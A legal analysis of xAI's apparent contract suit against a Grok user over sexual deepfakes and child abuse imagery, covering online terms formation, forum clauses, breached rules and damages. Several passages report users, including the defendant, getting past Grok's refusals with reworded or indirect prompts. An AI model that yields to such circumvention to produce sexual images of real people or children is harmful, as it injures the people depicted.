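The Guardian published the newest known test on October 1. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but declined some requests to remove a dress. Grok was among those that declined, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), but it then offered a "less explicit version" of the edit. xAI declined to comment. The portrait showed an invented adult, and the accounts of the test don't suggest that the reporter pressed Grok the way the defendant allegedly did.

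In a statement that Rankin reported on November 23, the company said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that its measures included "actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement". Virginia alleges instead that the companies were slow to close workarounds that users were sharing openly. The tests show that by October Grok was refusing at least some blunt requests of the kind it had granted by the million in January, but there is no good public evidence that it would keep refusing if a user kept rewording them.

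## Whether the defendant agreed to xAI's terms

To win damages, xAI must prove that it had a contract with the defendant, that it did its part, that the defendant breached the contract, and that xAI suffered a loss. xAI's part consisted mainly of giving the defendant access to Grok, so that should be easy to show. The contract is harder to prove. Two federal judges in California have refused to hold Grok users to xAI's terms because Grok's sign-up page did too little to draw attention to the terms.

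A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and an exchange of something of value. xAI offers access to Grok on its terms, and in return users make promises and sometimes pay a subscription fee. Any dispute would probably be about acceptance. Users don't sign a paper contract, so a court must decide from the web page and the user's clicks whether he agreed.

### How online terms bind a user

The safest way for a company to bind users to its terms is to make them tick a box or press a button to show they agree. Lawyers call this "clickwrap", and courts routinely enforce it. In February 2026 an Indiana federal court enforced a clickwrap agreement even on a Bitcoin cash machine, according to the law firm Proskauer. The other extreme is "browsewrap", where a site only posts a link to its terms and treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed. Courts seldom enforce browsewrap unless the user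 actually knew about the terms.

Grok's sign-up page is a "sign-in wrap", which falls between the two. A notice on the page links to the terms and tells users that they agree to them by continuing, but users don't have to open the link or tick a box. A court will enforce such terms, even if the user never read them, if the notice was reasonably conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person would have noticed it, and the user then did something that clearly showed agreement.

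Texas courts ask much the same questions, and the exact wording of a notice can matter. Haynes Boone (2025), a law firm that summarizes rulings from Texas and neighboring states, describes a notice that failed because it didn't make clear that pressing "NEXT" meant accepting the terms. Users could have thought they were only agreeing to receive the terms.

A company can also change its terms later and treat continued use as acceptance if it gives users adequate notice. xAI gives very little notice. It updates the date at the top of the terms and treats anyone who keeps using Grok as having accepted the new version. Facebook's early terms at least provided for posting notice of changes on the site, according to a Texas federal order published by Counsel Stack (2023).

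In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, applying Maryland law, refused to enforce an arbitration clause on a rent-payment site because the company could change its terms without telling users. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* compares that ruling with *Harris v. Blockbuster*, a 2009 decision from the Northern District of Texas. Both rulings concerned arbitration clauses, so neither would necessarily free a user from a promise not to misuse the service. They would be a bigger problem for xAI if it relied on a change it made to its terms after the defendant signed up.

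### Which version applied

xAI has changed its consumer terms at least four times since June 2025. The alleged use ran from December 8, 2025 to February 18, 2026, so the most likely candidate is the version that appeared in early November. Visualping, a service that tracks changes to web pages, detected it on November 5. Zhu (2025), in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, reported that it shortened the time limit for federal claims, extended the Texas forum clause to affiliates such as X Corp., and let xAI sue users in their own countries. There are no known reports of another change before February 18.

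| Version | Courts named for disputes | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | State and federal courts in Tarrant County | Replaced about a month before the alleged use began |
| Early November 2025 | Tarrant County, according to Zhu | Apparently in force throughout the alleged use |
| April 10, 2026 | The federal court for the Northern District of Texas, or state courts in Wichita or Tarrant County | Took effect seven weeks after the alleged use ended |
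| October 27, 2026 | Federal or state courts in Wichita or Tarrant County, with arbitration as a fallback | Took effect three months after xAI sued |

If the defendant opened both accounts after the terms changed in November, the November version is the only one he could have agreed to. If he opened one earlier, xAI could rely on the June terms for that account or argue that he accepted the November terms by continuing to use Grok. The coverage doesn't give the dates he allegedly opened the accounts.

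Which version of the terms applied probably matters little for breach. The June 2025 and April 2026 terms ban the sexualization of children in identical words, and the version between them very likely bans it too. The version matters much more for where xAI could sue.

xAI must also show that the defendant used Grok's own website or apps, because its terms don't cover the use of Grok inside X. Under the June 2025 terms, which SpaceXSI keeps online, "Use of Grok on the X platform is not governed by these Terms." The April and October 2026 versions have the same exclusion. Anyone using Grok inside X must instead agree to the terms of X Corp., a separate company. xAI alleges that the defendant opened "multiple xAI accounts," which suggests that he used its website or apps. xAI's terms would still apply if he logged in to Grok's website with an X account.

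### The California rulings on Grok's screens

On August 13, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal court in San Jose found in *Skaggs v. X.AI* that a Grok user had never had notice of the forum clause in xAI's terms. The user, who had opened his account in September 2025, filed a proposed class action accusing xAI of disclosing users' private queries to other companies. xAI asked Freeman to move the case to Texas under the clause. The user argued that he had never had notice of it, but did not argue that it was unfair.

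PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the fullest account of the order. The sign-up page had a black background, a large white heading and four stacked buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. Just below the buttons was a line for people who already had an account. At the very bottom, below an empty space, was gray text stating that users agreed to the Terms of Service and Privacy Policy by continuing. Both document names were white, underlined and linked.

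xAI called this notice "a prominent banner" directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman pointed out that a new user picks one button and then has no reason to read on, least of all past a line meant for existing users. The white links barely stood out from the light gray words beside them. The only colorful thing on the page was the Google logo, which likely drew the eye away from the notice.

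xAI also argued that the user had agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message, because the chat page carried a notice to that effect. Freeman rejected this too. The box for typing a query was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between to lead a user down to it. The links weren't even underlined.

One part of the ruling would help xAI in Texas. Freeman thought that someone who opened an account even though Grok didn't require one, and then used it repeatedly, should expect some terms to apply. The defendant allegedly opened at least two accounts and used Grok for ten weeks. But Freeman treated that expectation as only one factor, and it could not make up for a notice that users were likely to miss.

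A second judge in the same district, Noël Wise, reached the same result on October 22 in a dispute over subscription renewals. Wise adopted Freeman's analysis of the sign-up screen, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor who specializes in internet law, notes another weakness in the screen: the notice refers to "continuing", while the buttons are labeled "Sign up with". Wise didn't expressly address this mismatch, but Goldman thinks that under the precedents that apply in California, it could be enough to defeat xAI's argument that users agreed to the terms.

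The user in Wise's case joined in March 2025, and the user in Freeman's joined in September 2025. Both saw the same sign-up screen, so the defendant may well have seen it too if he signed up later that year. xAI would have to show that it had changed the screen by then, that he registered another way, or that the notice was good enough under Texas law.

Paying for Grok might count as a separate agreement to xAI's terms. The user in Wise's case bought a $30 subscription four months after joining, but according to Bot Mutiny, xAI relies on his original sign-up, not the purchase. If the defendant paid for Grok, the checkout page would help xAI only if it presented the terms more clearly than the sign-up page did.

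On September 28 a California federal judge also refused to pause a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women suing allege that Grok made the deepfakes of them. Law360's summary doesn't mention the terms, so the decision shouldn't count as another ruling that the sign-up notice was inadequate.

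In a dispute that KQED covered, xAI argued that three X users had clicked "Got it" on notices of updated terms and kept using their accounts. The users' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had never specified which user saw which screen. To show that the defendant agreed to its terms, xAI may need a dated copy of the page he saw and a record of what he clicked.

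### How far those rulings reach

The California rulings do not bind Judge O'Connor, because one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another. Freeman and Wise also applied California contract law and the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, while Texas is in the Fifth Circuit. O'Connor may find their reasoning persuasive, but he can reach a different conclusion about the same screen.

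Courts sometimes stop a company from rearguing a point it has already lost against someone else. The defendant could ask the court to do that here, but the request would probably fail. The legal standard has to be the same in both cases, and xAI lost the earlier one under California law. The earlier decision also has to be sufficiently final, and an order refusing to move a case often isn't.

xAI can cite several decisions in its favor, though most concern X's terms and X's sign-up pages. It gave Freeman five. In two of them, the users conceded that they had seen the terms. In a third, X had put blue links between the buttons, where users were more likely to notice them. The court there enforced the terms even though the user said he had signed up through Google, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025) recounts. Freeman stressed that minor differences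 in design can decide a case, so these rulings say little about Grok's gray notice.

A New York judge sided with X again on October 15, relying partly on a user's click on "Got it" in a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that clicking the button signaled acceptance, since nothing in the pop-up indicated that it did. The user had no lawyer and did not dispute clicking it. Goldman thinks X might have had a harder time against a competent lawyer.

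### The forum clause and Wichita Falls

A forum clause fixes which courts may hear disputes, and the Supreme Court has told federal judges to enforce valid ones in all but exceptional cases. Under xAI's clause, the user also consents to the jurisdiction of the Texas courts, which may be essential here. A Texas court usually can't hear a case against an out-of-state resident merely because he made a contract with a Texas company. Without the clause, xAI would have to show that the defendant had other meaningful ties to Texas, and the public account of the allegations doesn't suggest any.

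xAI filed in the Wichita Falls Division, which doesn't fit the June 2025 wording. That clause sends disputes "exclusively" to state and federal courts in Tarrant County, where the federal courthouse is in Fort Worth. Wichita Falls is in Wichita County, about a hundred miles away. If Zhu's account is right, the November version still pointed to Tarrant County, so the mismatch remained throughout the alleged use.

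The April 2026 wording does allow the filing, because it names the whole Northern District of Texas, which includes Wichita Falls. SpaceXSI also wrote that the clause applies "regardless of when the conduct relating to the dispute arose or occurred". But a company can't impose a new term on a former user just by declaring that it covers past conduct. The defendant would have to accept it, and the last use xAI alleges was on February 18. Unless he used Grok after April 10 or agreed to the new terms some other way, the April clause probably doesn't bind him.

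xAI could instead rely on the clause, new in November, that lets it sue users in their own countries. The April version, whose text is clearer on this point than Zhu's summary, allows xAI to use any competent court in the user's country "that has jurisdiction and venue over the claim". If the November wording was the same, it would let xAI sue outside Tarrant County, but only in a court that already had power over the defendant.

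The mismatch is unlikely to defeat the lawsuit. Fort Worth and Wichita Falls are divisions of the same federal court, so xAI can argue that someone who consented to one consented to the court as a whole. If O'Connor disagreed about the division, the natural remedy would be to move the case to Fort Worth, where he also hears cases. A judge can raise the question without waiting for a defendant to do so. FindLaw's *X Corp. v. Apple, Inc* shows that when X and xAI sued Apple in Fort Worth, the judge ordered the parties to explain the case's connection to that division, then kept the case.

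The choice of district has also drawn criticism. PC Gamer noted that X chose the Northern District for its terms even though it is based in the Western District, which has far fewer Republican-appointed judges. xAI's main office, in Austin, is also in the Western District. Goldman told KQED that the companies were "doing a form of judge shopping". That criticism is fair, but companies may generally choose a court that suits them, and doing so wouldn't normally invalidate a forum clause.

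The terms also include a clause choosing Texas law, but xAI can't use it to prove that the contract exists, since the clause is itself part of the contract. O'Connor would first have to decide which state's law governs whether the parties agreed. Texas and South Carolina are the obvious candidates. Both apply ordinary contract principles, so which one he picks probably won't change the result. If he finds a valid contract, Texas law will govern the rest of the claim.

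xAI has since added a fallback. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found it in a version dated October 12, two months after the *Skaggs* ruling. If the forum clause proves unenforceable, the dispute goes to private arbitration. This helps only when a user agreed to the terms but the forum clause itself is invalid. If he never agreed, the arbitration clause fails too, as xAI found in Wise's court. xAI has little reason to use the fallback against the defendant anyway. Under SpaceXSI's October 27 terms, an arbitrator cannot grant an injunction, so xAI could not get its permanent ban that way.

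### xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair

xAI's earlier contract suit before O'Connor is also about a forum clause. The woman it is suing, Ashley St. Clair, is the mother of one of Musk's children. Her New York lawsuit, filed in January 2026, is over sexual images that she says Grok made of her, and xAI argues that filing it there broke terms she had accepted as an X user. St. Clair told Fortune that the terms don't apply, because she is suing over images made without her consent and not over her own use of the platform. The defendant couldn't say the same, since xAI is suing him over exactly what he allegedly did with Grok.

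The New York court enforced the clause on June 23. PPC Land reports that St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, so Freeman didn't treat that ruling as a guide to Grok's sign-up page. In July the New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas while the plaintiff asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). In August xAI asked O'Connor not to dismiss its separate contract suit, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

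Goldman's review of cases on X's terms includes the latest known ruling in the contract suit, dated October 20, 2026. Whichever way the ruling went, it is a better guide to O'Connor's thinking than the California decisions, though an imperfect one for this case. A win for xAI would show that he will enforce X's terms against a user who admits seeing them, but not that Grok's page gave adequate notice. A loss might have nothing to do with notice, because the suit also raises the question of whether suing in the wrong court is a breach for which a company can recover damages.

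### False identities, two accounts and silence

Using a false name would generally not free the defendant from a contract, as long as xAI could prove who agreed to it. A deceived company can sometimes cancel a contract, but the person who deceived it usually can't rely on the lie to get out of it. xAI's terms also require accurate registration details, so registering under a false identity could itself be a breach.

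If he instead used another real person's account, that person's agreement wouldn't automatically bind him. xAI would have to show that he accepted the terms himself, perhaps by using Grok after he knew about them.

Two accounts would probably strengthen xAI's case because each registration gave the defendant another chance to see the notice, although a second showing wouldn't make an inconspicuous notice conspicuous. A suspension message could help xAI more. If xAI closed the first account and told him that he had violated its Terms of Service, he knew that there were terms when he opened the second. xAI could then argue that he had actual notice, and the design of the page would matter much less. A refusal from Grok would have a similar effect if it linked to the terms, but not if it only mentioned "content moderation guardrails", because that would not tell him that he was entering a contract.

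Under xAI's terms, a person it has previously removed may not use Grok. If xAI banned the defendant before he opened the second account, he could argue that it had refused to contract with him and that the second account therefore created no agreement. xAI would have the stronger argument, which is that it offered the terms to anyone who registered and that he accepted them while hiding who he was.

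If the defendant never answers the lawsuit, xAI can show much more easily that he agreed to its terms. By defaulting, he would admit facts alleged in the complaint, which might include that he registered for the accounts and continued past a notice of the terms. If the complaint says only that he "agreed", without explaining how, the judge could reasonably ask for more, because that is close to a legal conclusion.

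Whether the defendant agreed to the terms would also matter when Judge O'Connor checked the court's jurisdiction over him. If jurisdiction rests on the forum clause, the judge must be satisfied that the defendant accepted that clause. But the defendant loses the objection that xAI chose the wrong division if he doesn't raise it in time.

In a recent California case published by Counsel Stack (2026), a user suing X didn't respond to the company's request to move the case to the Northern District of Texas. The judge granted the request, following an earlier ruling for X.

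If the defendant responds, his best defense to the contract claim may be that the sign-up page gave inadequate notice of xAI's terms. This defense need not conflict with his right to stay silent in the criminal case, because the test is what a reasonable user would have noticed. His lawyer could argue it from screenshots, without the defendant saying that he opened the accounts.

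## Which terms xAI says were broken

If the defendant accepted xAI's terms, xAI must then show that he broke them. The alleged images of children would clearly break rules that very likely applied throughout the alleged use. The case is less clear for the images of adults, because one of the rules xAI quotes against him probably didn't exist yet.

### The four rules

In the excerpts Techdirt published, the complaint quotes four "expressly forbidden activities" and attributes them to the Terms of Service and the Acceptable Use Policy together. The policy is a separate list of forbidden uses, but the June 2025 terms on SpaceXSI's website require users to follow it, so breaking the policy also breaks the terms. Three of the four rules already appear in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on January 2, 2025.

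| Rule | Alleged act | What xAI must show | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violating a person's privacy or right of publicity | Making sexual images of people without their knowledge or consent | The people are real, they didn't consent, and the images violated one of these rights | Policy of January 2, 2025, and terms of June 9, 2025 |
| No undressing real persons or altering their images to show them in an intimate or sexual context | Turning ordinary photographs into sexual ones | He used Grok to alter a real person's image in this way | Policy only; absent in January 2025, present by July 12, 2026 |
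| No depicting a person's likeness in a pornographic manner | Making explicit images and videos of the people in the photographs | The result is pornographic and shows a recognizable person | Policy only, January 2, 2025 |
| No sexualizing or exploiting children | Making sexual images of minors | The person depicted is a child, and he used Grok to sexualize or exploit that child | Policy of January 2, 2025, and terms of June 9, 2025 |

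After quoting these rules, the complaint specifies only two breaches. It alleges that the defendant violated people's privacy or publicity rights by making explicit images of them without their consent, and that he sexualized or exploited children by making CSAM. It lists these "among" various other breaches, which leaves xAI room to allege more. Both rules are in the June 2025 and April 2026 terms, so the version in force during the alleged use very likely contained them too.

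xAI's case is strongest on the rule about children. That rule doesn't depend on consent and is broader than the legal definition of CSAM, so an image could break it without being criminal. The photograph itself may be enough to show that a young child is underage, but xAI might need other proof of an older teenager's age.

For the adults depicted, xAI has chosen a rule that is harder to enforce than it needed to be. The right of publicity is a person's right to control how others exploit their name or likeness, usually for money, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the defendant sold anything. Privacy fits better, but Texas courts recognize only certain kinds of privacy violation, such as intruding on someone's private affairs or publicizing private facts. A fake image that a user makes at home and shows to nobody fits neither of these very well. xAI can reply that "privacy" in a consumer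 contract has its ordinary meaning, which is probably the better reading, and that most people would think a secret sexual image of them violated their privacy. The alleged distribution would strengthen xAI's case if xAI could prove that it included images of the adults.

The ban on pornographic likenesses avoids most of this. It has no exception for consent, so xAI wouldn't need the adults to testify that they never agreed. But the January 2025 policy lists such depictions as examples of "illegal activities", so the defendant could argue that it bans only those that break some law. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but not to make one privately. xAI would answer that the policy explicitly forbids pornographic likenesses, so xAI doesn't need to identify a statute.

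The policy also helps xAI because it covers what people do with Grok's "Outputs", meaning the text, images and videos Grok produces. The items on harm and abuse in the June 2025 terms don't mention outputs. If the defendant sent images to other people through another company's app, xAI could more naturally call that a breach of the policy than of those items.

### When xAI banned undressing

ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) shows that the tracking service first captured the undressing ban on July 12, 2026, two days before xAI sued, so the rule existed by then but may be older. ConductAtlas' *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) gives May 11, 2026 as the date of the policy's last update, which makes that the most likely date for the new rule. However, the record doesn't make clear whether the date came from xAI, and an earlier revision could have added the ban.

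Small differences in wording also suggest that xAI quoted a recent version. The complaint has "Sexualizing or exploiting children", while the 2025 policy has "The sexualization or exploitation of children". The complaint's wording matches SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which is dated August 14, after xAI sued, and so must have kept the wording from the version then in force. This isn't necessarily misleading, because xAI introduces the list in the present tense, as what it "strictly prohibits", and doesn't claim in the published excerpts that every item applied in December.

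If the ban dates from May, it covers none of the alleged acts, since the last alleged use was on February 18. If xAI added it in January, during the scandal, it might cover the final weeks, provided that the defendant's continued use counted as acceptance. It couldn't cover anything he did between December 8 and the change.

The technical limits of January 14 were not such a ban. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes xAI as saying it had "implemented technological measures", which means a change to the software. A company can block something without making users promise not to try it. The announcement also concerned the Grok account on X, where xAI's own terms don't apply.

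xAI doesn't lose much if the undressing ban drops out. The older rule on pornographic likenesses would still cover explicit images of adults, and the rule on children would cover any sexualized image of a minor. What falls between them is the sexualized but not pornographic image of an adult, such as an edit that puts a clothed woman in underwear. For those images xAI would have to rely on privacy and publicity rights. The complaint mostly alleges "sexually explicit" material, so this group may well be small.

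The date could still be a problem if the defendant defaults, because Judge O'Connor would have to notice on his own that one of the four quoted rules may be newer than the conduct. He could avoid this by relying on the other three.

### Refused requests

Most of the allegations reported in the press concern requests that Grok refused, so it matters whether making a request is itself a breach. The August 2026 policy bans "attempting to generate" illegal content. The 2025 policy and the June 2025 terms have no general ban on attempts, so the defendant could argue that a refused request did not breach either document.

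That argument is weak for images of children, because attempting to make CSAM is itself a federal crime and the June 2025 terms require users to obey all applicable laws. It is stronger for images of adults, because if Grok refused to make a pornographic image, no one's likeness appeared in one. xAI would do well to build its case on finished images and use the refusals as evidence of what the defendant knew.

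### Getting around the safeguards

xAI's account of the case is largely about circumvention, but in the published excerpts it doesn't plead circumvention as one of the two numbered breaches. The accusation that the defendant used Grok "to circumvent safeguards" comes later, where xAI argues that he must cover its legal costs. It could still fall under the "various other breaches".

The June 2025 terms forbid "Disrupting, interfering with, or unauthorized access to the Service or its safety systems". Rewording a request fits this wording poorly. A user who types into the ordinary prompt box isn't gaining access to a safety system, and the system isn't disrupted if it goes on checking every request. "Interfering" is the most promising word for xAI, since a prompt written to deceive a filter interferes with it in a loose sense. On a stricter reading, interference means tampering with the system,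 and Tech Brew saw no evidence of hacking.

The January 2025 policy has a much better rule, "Don't circumvent safeguards". It exempts only people with xAI's permission, such as members of a red team, whom a company asks to attack its system to find flaws. Circumventing a safeguard means getting around it, which doesn't require breaking it. The rule was more than eleven months old when the alleged use began. By August 2026 the policy also banned "jailbreaking" and "adversarial prompting", two names for writing prompts that get an AI system to ignore its restrictions. These newer terms describe the alleged conduct more exactly, but xAI can rely on the earlier rule without them.

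Even under the older rule, xAI would have to compare the prompts. A user who responds to a refusal by asking for something milder that Grok allows has adapted to the safeguard, while one who asks for the same forbidden image in disguised language has circumvented it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, relaying an investigation by WIRED, describes users who avoided explicit words and used indirect descriptions to get graphic results. The complaint alleges something similar when it calls the defendant's prompts "misleading". A series of prompts in which he kept the same aim but hid it would be good evidence of circumvention, unless every prompt failed, because then he would not have got around the safeguard.

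The alleged false identities are easier to match to a rule, because the June 2025 terms require accurate registration details. If the defendant gave a false name when he signed up, he broke that rule whatever he later did with Grok. The published excerpts don't list this as a separate breach either. It would be simple to prove but would probably bring little in damages by itself, because a false name on a form rarely costs a company anything.

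A term that the coverage doesn't mention could also apply to the uploads. Users promise that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" for whatever they put into Grok, and someone who uploads a stranger's photograph may well lack them. The June 2025 version doesn't make clear whether users need permission from the person in the picture or only from the photographer. The October 2026 terms require consent for a person's image or likeness, but they came too late to apply to this case.

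### "Spicy" mode and Musk's own posts

The defendant could most naturally argue that xAI sold Grok as a tool for making sexual images. In August 2025, xAI launched a "spicy" mode that could generate photorealistic nudity, and it later added image editing, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes*. Tech Brew found it awkward for a company with such a mode to call Grok a "neutral tool". Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that 35 state attorneys general wrote that xAI had designed certain behavior as "a feature, not a bug" and cited the mode as an example.

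Musk also called Grok's joke edit of him in a bikini "perfect". The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), a January 5 letter to regulators, accuses him of trying to make the undressing features "a joke".

The defendant would be arguing waiver. A party waives a contractual right by deliberately giving it up, either in words or by acting inconsistently with keeping it. The defendant's argument would be that if xAI advertised explicit images and its chief executive encouraged edits of real people, the company can't now sue a customer for making both.

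xAI's first answer would be its no-waiver clause. Under the June 2025 terms, its "failure to assert any right or provision" doesn't waive that right. Texas courts take such clauses seriously. In *Shields v. Bradberry* (2017), the Texas Supreme Court held that a landlord who kept accepting late rent had not lost the protection of a no-waiver clause in the lease. By the same logic, xAI could tolerate thousands of other users and still sue this one. The account suspensions it claims for 2026 also make it hard to argue that it had abandoned its rules, though most of them may have come after the alleged use ended.

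The clause is only a partial answer to the argument. It protects a company that fails to enforce a rule, but promoting the forbidden use goes further than that, and a court could find that the clause doesn't cover it. The clause also provides that waiving one term doesn't waive any other, so even if the "spicy" mode relaxed the rule on pornography, the rule on children would still apply.

The mode also doesn't closely match what the defendant allegedly did. xAI can let users make nude pictures of invented adults without permitting them to make nude pictures of real people. According to the Consumer Federation, the original app made it harder to use real photos, which suggests xAI initially distinguished between the two. The group complained that xAI dropped this distinction in late December, when the Grok account on X began undressing people in photos on command. The defendant had allegedly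 started weeks earlier, so he can't have relied then on that change or on Musk's picture.

The "spicy" mode may help the defendant more on the meaning of the policy. He could argue that a ban on depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", read literally, might seem to forbid what xAI was selling, which left users unable to tell what the rule prohibited. xAI could sensibly answer that a "likeness" must be of a real person, so an invented figure doesn't count. A court would likely accept that reading, and it is hard to see how anyone could upload a photograph of a real woman and believe that the result was not her likeness.

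The defense fails for images of children. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on January 2, in the middle of the alleged use, that xAI's policy prohibited the sexualization of children. No advertisement could have overridden that prohibition, because a company cannot license a crime. All of these arguments also face a practical obstacle. To show that marketing misled him, the defendant would probably have to testify about what he saw and why he used Grok, which a man awaiting trial should avoid.

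He could try a narrower argument from the text of the policy, which says that violations could lead to action against a user's account, "up to suspension or termination". That wording seems to make termination the most severe penalty, and it doesn't mention lawsuits. But Texas courts don't normally treat a remedy listed in a contract as the only one unless the contract clearly makes it so, and the word "could" doesn't.

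### Masnick's objection

In its complaint, xAI sets out its terms and how it says the defendant broke them. Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's article on the lawsuit, objects that this argument has no obvious limit. He points out that it doesn't depend on law-breaking, and asks whether Musk could sue any user for violating any part of the terms. His question is more telling because he agrees with xAI on a basic point, having long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do.

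Besides abuse, the June 2025 terms forbid "Misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". The 2025 policy also asks users to "be a good human". A student who submits an essay written by Grok as his own has arguably broken both.

The usual reply is that every contract works this way. Anyone who breaks a promise can in theory be sued, but few are, because a plaintiff who wants damages must show a real loss. The student's essay causes xAI no measurable loss, so xAI would spend far more on lawyers than it could recover, and a judge would have little patience with the case.

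I find that reply only partly reassuring.

It fits a claim for damages, but xAI also wants a declaration and a ban, which don't depend on proving a sum of money in the same way. The threat of a suit can also be effective without a judgment, since an ordinary user can't easily afford to defend a case in Texas. xAI is already suing Ashley St. Clair, in a case Law360 lists, over an alleged breach that was not a crime. That suit shows that Masnick's worry is not hypothetical, though it doesn't weaken the claim against this defendant.

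### Why xAI didn't sue for hacking

Microsoft made different claims in December 2024, when it sued a group in federal court in Virginia over stolen access keys to its image generator. Such keys identify a paying customer's software to an online service. Microsoft sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and a federal racketeering law.

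Early in the case, the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four people it accused of developing the tools. Those steps disrupted the alleged scheme but didn't settle how far the three laws apply to the misuse of an AI system.

None of the three fits the Grok case as well. The anti-hacking law prohibits unauthorized access, and xAI gave the defendant access when he opened an account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper reason had not violated that law, because he was entitled to use the database. A Grok user who types forbidden requests is much like that officer. xAI would have a better argument if it had banned the defendant and he had returned under a false name, since some courts treat use after an express ban as unauthorized.

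The relevant part of the copyright act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Grok's safeguards control what the system will produce, not access to an existing work. The racketeering law requires a pattern of crimes connected to some kind of organization. Microsoft described a network of people who built, supplied and used tools, whereas xAI describes one man with two accounts.

A contract claim avoids all of these difficulties. xAI must prove that the defendant made an agreement, that he did what he had promised not to do, and that xAI suffered a loss as a result, but it doesn't have to prove that he broke into anything. A contract claim would have suited Microsoft less well, because someone who uses another customer's stolen key may never have agreed to anything in his own name.

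## Damages, a court declaration and a permanent ban

If xAI proves that the defendant accepted its terms and broke them, the court still has to decide which remedies to grant. Damages are the hardest to win because xAI has to show what losses this one user caused. A permanent ban from Grok is easier to justify, but it would add fairly little to what xAI can already do.

### What xAI says it lost

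xAI has put no figure on its damages. In the excerpts that Techdirt published, its claim of loss is a single sentence, which asserts that it "has been damaged" by the defendant's breaches. Brittain quotes a fuller passage, in which xAI accuses him of exposing "real victims to profound and lasting harm" and the company itself to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

The harm to the people depicted is by far the most serious item on that list, but xAI can't recover for it because contract damages compensate a plaintiff only for its own losses. A deliberate breach doesn't increase those damages, since Texas law doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

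The legal risk xAI faces is not yet a loss, and if people depicted in the images sue the company, its costs would fall under a separate claim that the defendant promised to cover such costs. The remaining possible losses are harm to xAI's reputation and whatever it spent on dealing with the defendant.

### When Texas law compensates a loss

Texas courts distinguish direct damages, which often give a plaintiff what the contract promised, from consequential damages, which cover further losses that resulted from the breach. An unpaid bill, for example, is a direct loss. In the reported passages, xAI doesn't allege that the defendant owes it fees, so most of the damages it could claim are probably consequential.

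*Signature Industrial Services, LLC and Jeffry Ogden v. International Paper Company*, a 2022 Texas Supreme Court ruling, explains what a plaintiff must prove to recover such losses. The breach must have caused them. When making the contract, the defendant must have had reason to foresee them as a probable result of breaking it. The plaintiff must also prove the amount with reasonable certainty, which doesn't require an exact figure but does require "objective facts, figures, or data".

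In that case a paper company refused to pay a contractor $2.4 million. The contractor nearly collapsed, and a jury awarded it $56.3 million for its lost market value. An appeals court allowed only $12.4 million, for the fall in the contractor's book value (its assets minus its debts). The Supreme Court rejected both amounts. The paper company couldn't have foreseen, when it signed the contract, that withholding the payment would destroy the contractor's market value, and the fall in book value was not a reasonably certain measure of the loss caused by the breach.

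*Supreme Court of Texas 2021-2022 Term Business Roundup*, the law firm Lehotsky Keller's review of the court's business rulings, treats it as a general rule that the effect of a breach on a company's market value is not reasonably foreseeable. xAI is therefore unlikely to recover damages for any fall in its own value.

### Harm to reputation

Texas courts sometimes award contract damages for a damaged reputation. In *Mead v. Johnson Group, Inc.* (Denton, 1981), the Texas Supreme Court restored a $3,000 award to a woman who had sold her real estate business to a buyer who promised to pay its debts but didn't. A bank then refused her a loan, stores closed her accounts and card companies turned her down. The court held that a plaintiff can recover for an injured credit reputation if the injury was a natural, probable and foreseeable result of the breach.

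The same probably does not apply to a company's general reputation. In *Hollywood Fantasy v. Gabor* (1998), the federal appeals court that covers Texas wrote that Texas law does not allow recovery of lost goodwill or business reputation for breach of contract. Blacklock cited that passage in a footnote. Judge O'Connor would normally have to follow the appeals court's reading of Texas law, which could end this part of xAI's claim before the court considers any evidence.

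xAI could argue that the reasoning in *Mead* should extend from credit to reputation in general. It would then need something like the refused loan and the closed accounts, such as a business customer who canceled and gave this defendant's conduct as the reason.

A company can establish reputational harm more easily if it sues for defamation, meaning a false statement that injures its reputation. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Texas Supreme Court has held that companies can suffer reputational injury and that courts can presume the worst kinds of false statement caused some. The company still needs evidence of the amount to support a large award. The presumption doesn't apply to contract claims, and xAI doesn't accuse the defendant of publishing anything false about it.

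Foreseeability may not be xAI's biggest difficulty here. Anyone who uses a company's product to make CSAM can expect harm to the company if the misuse becomes public, although the defendant could reply that he never expected it to become public.

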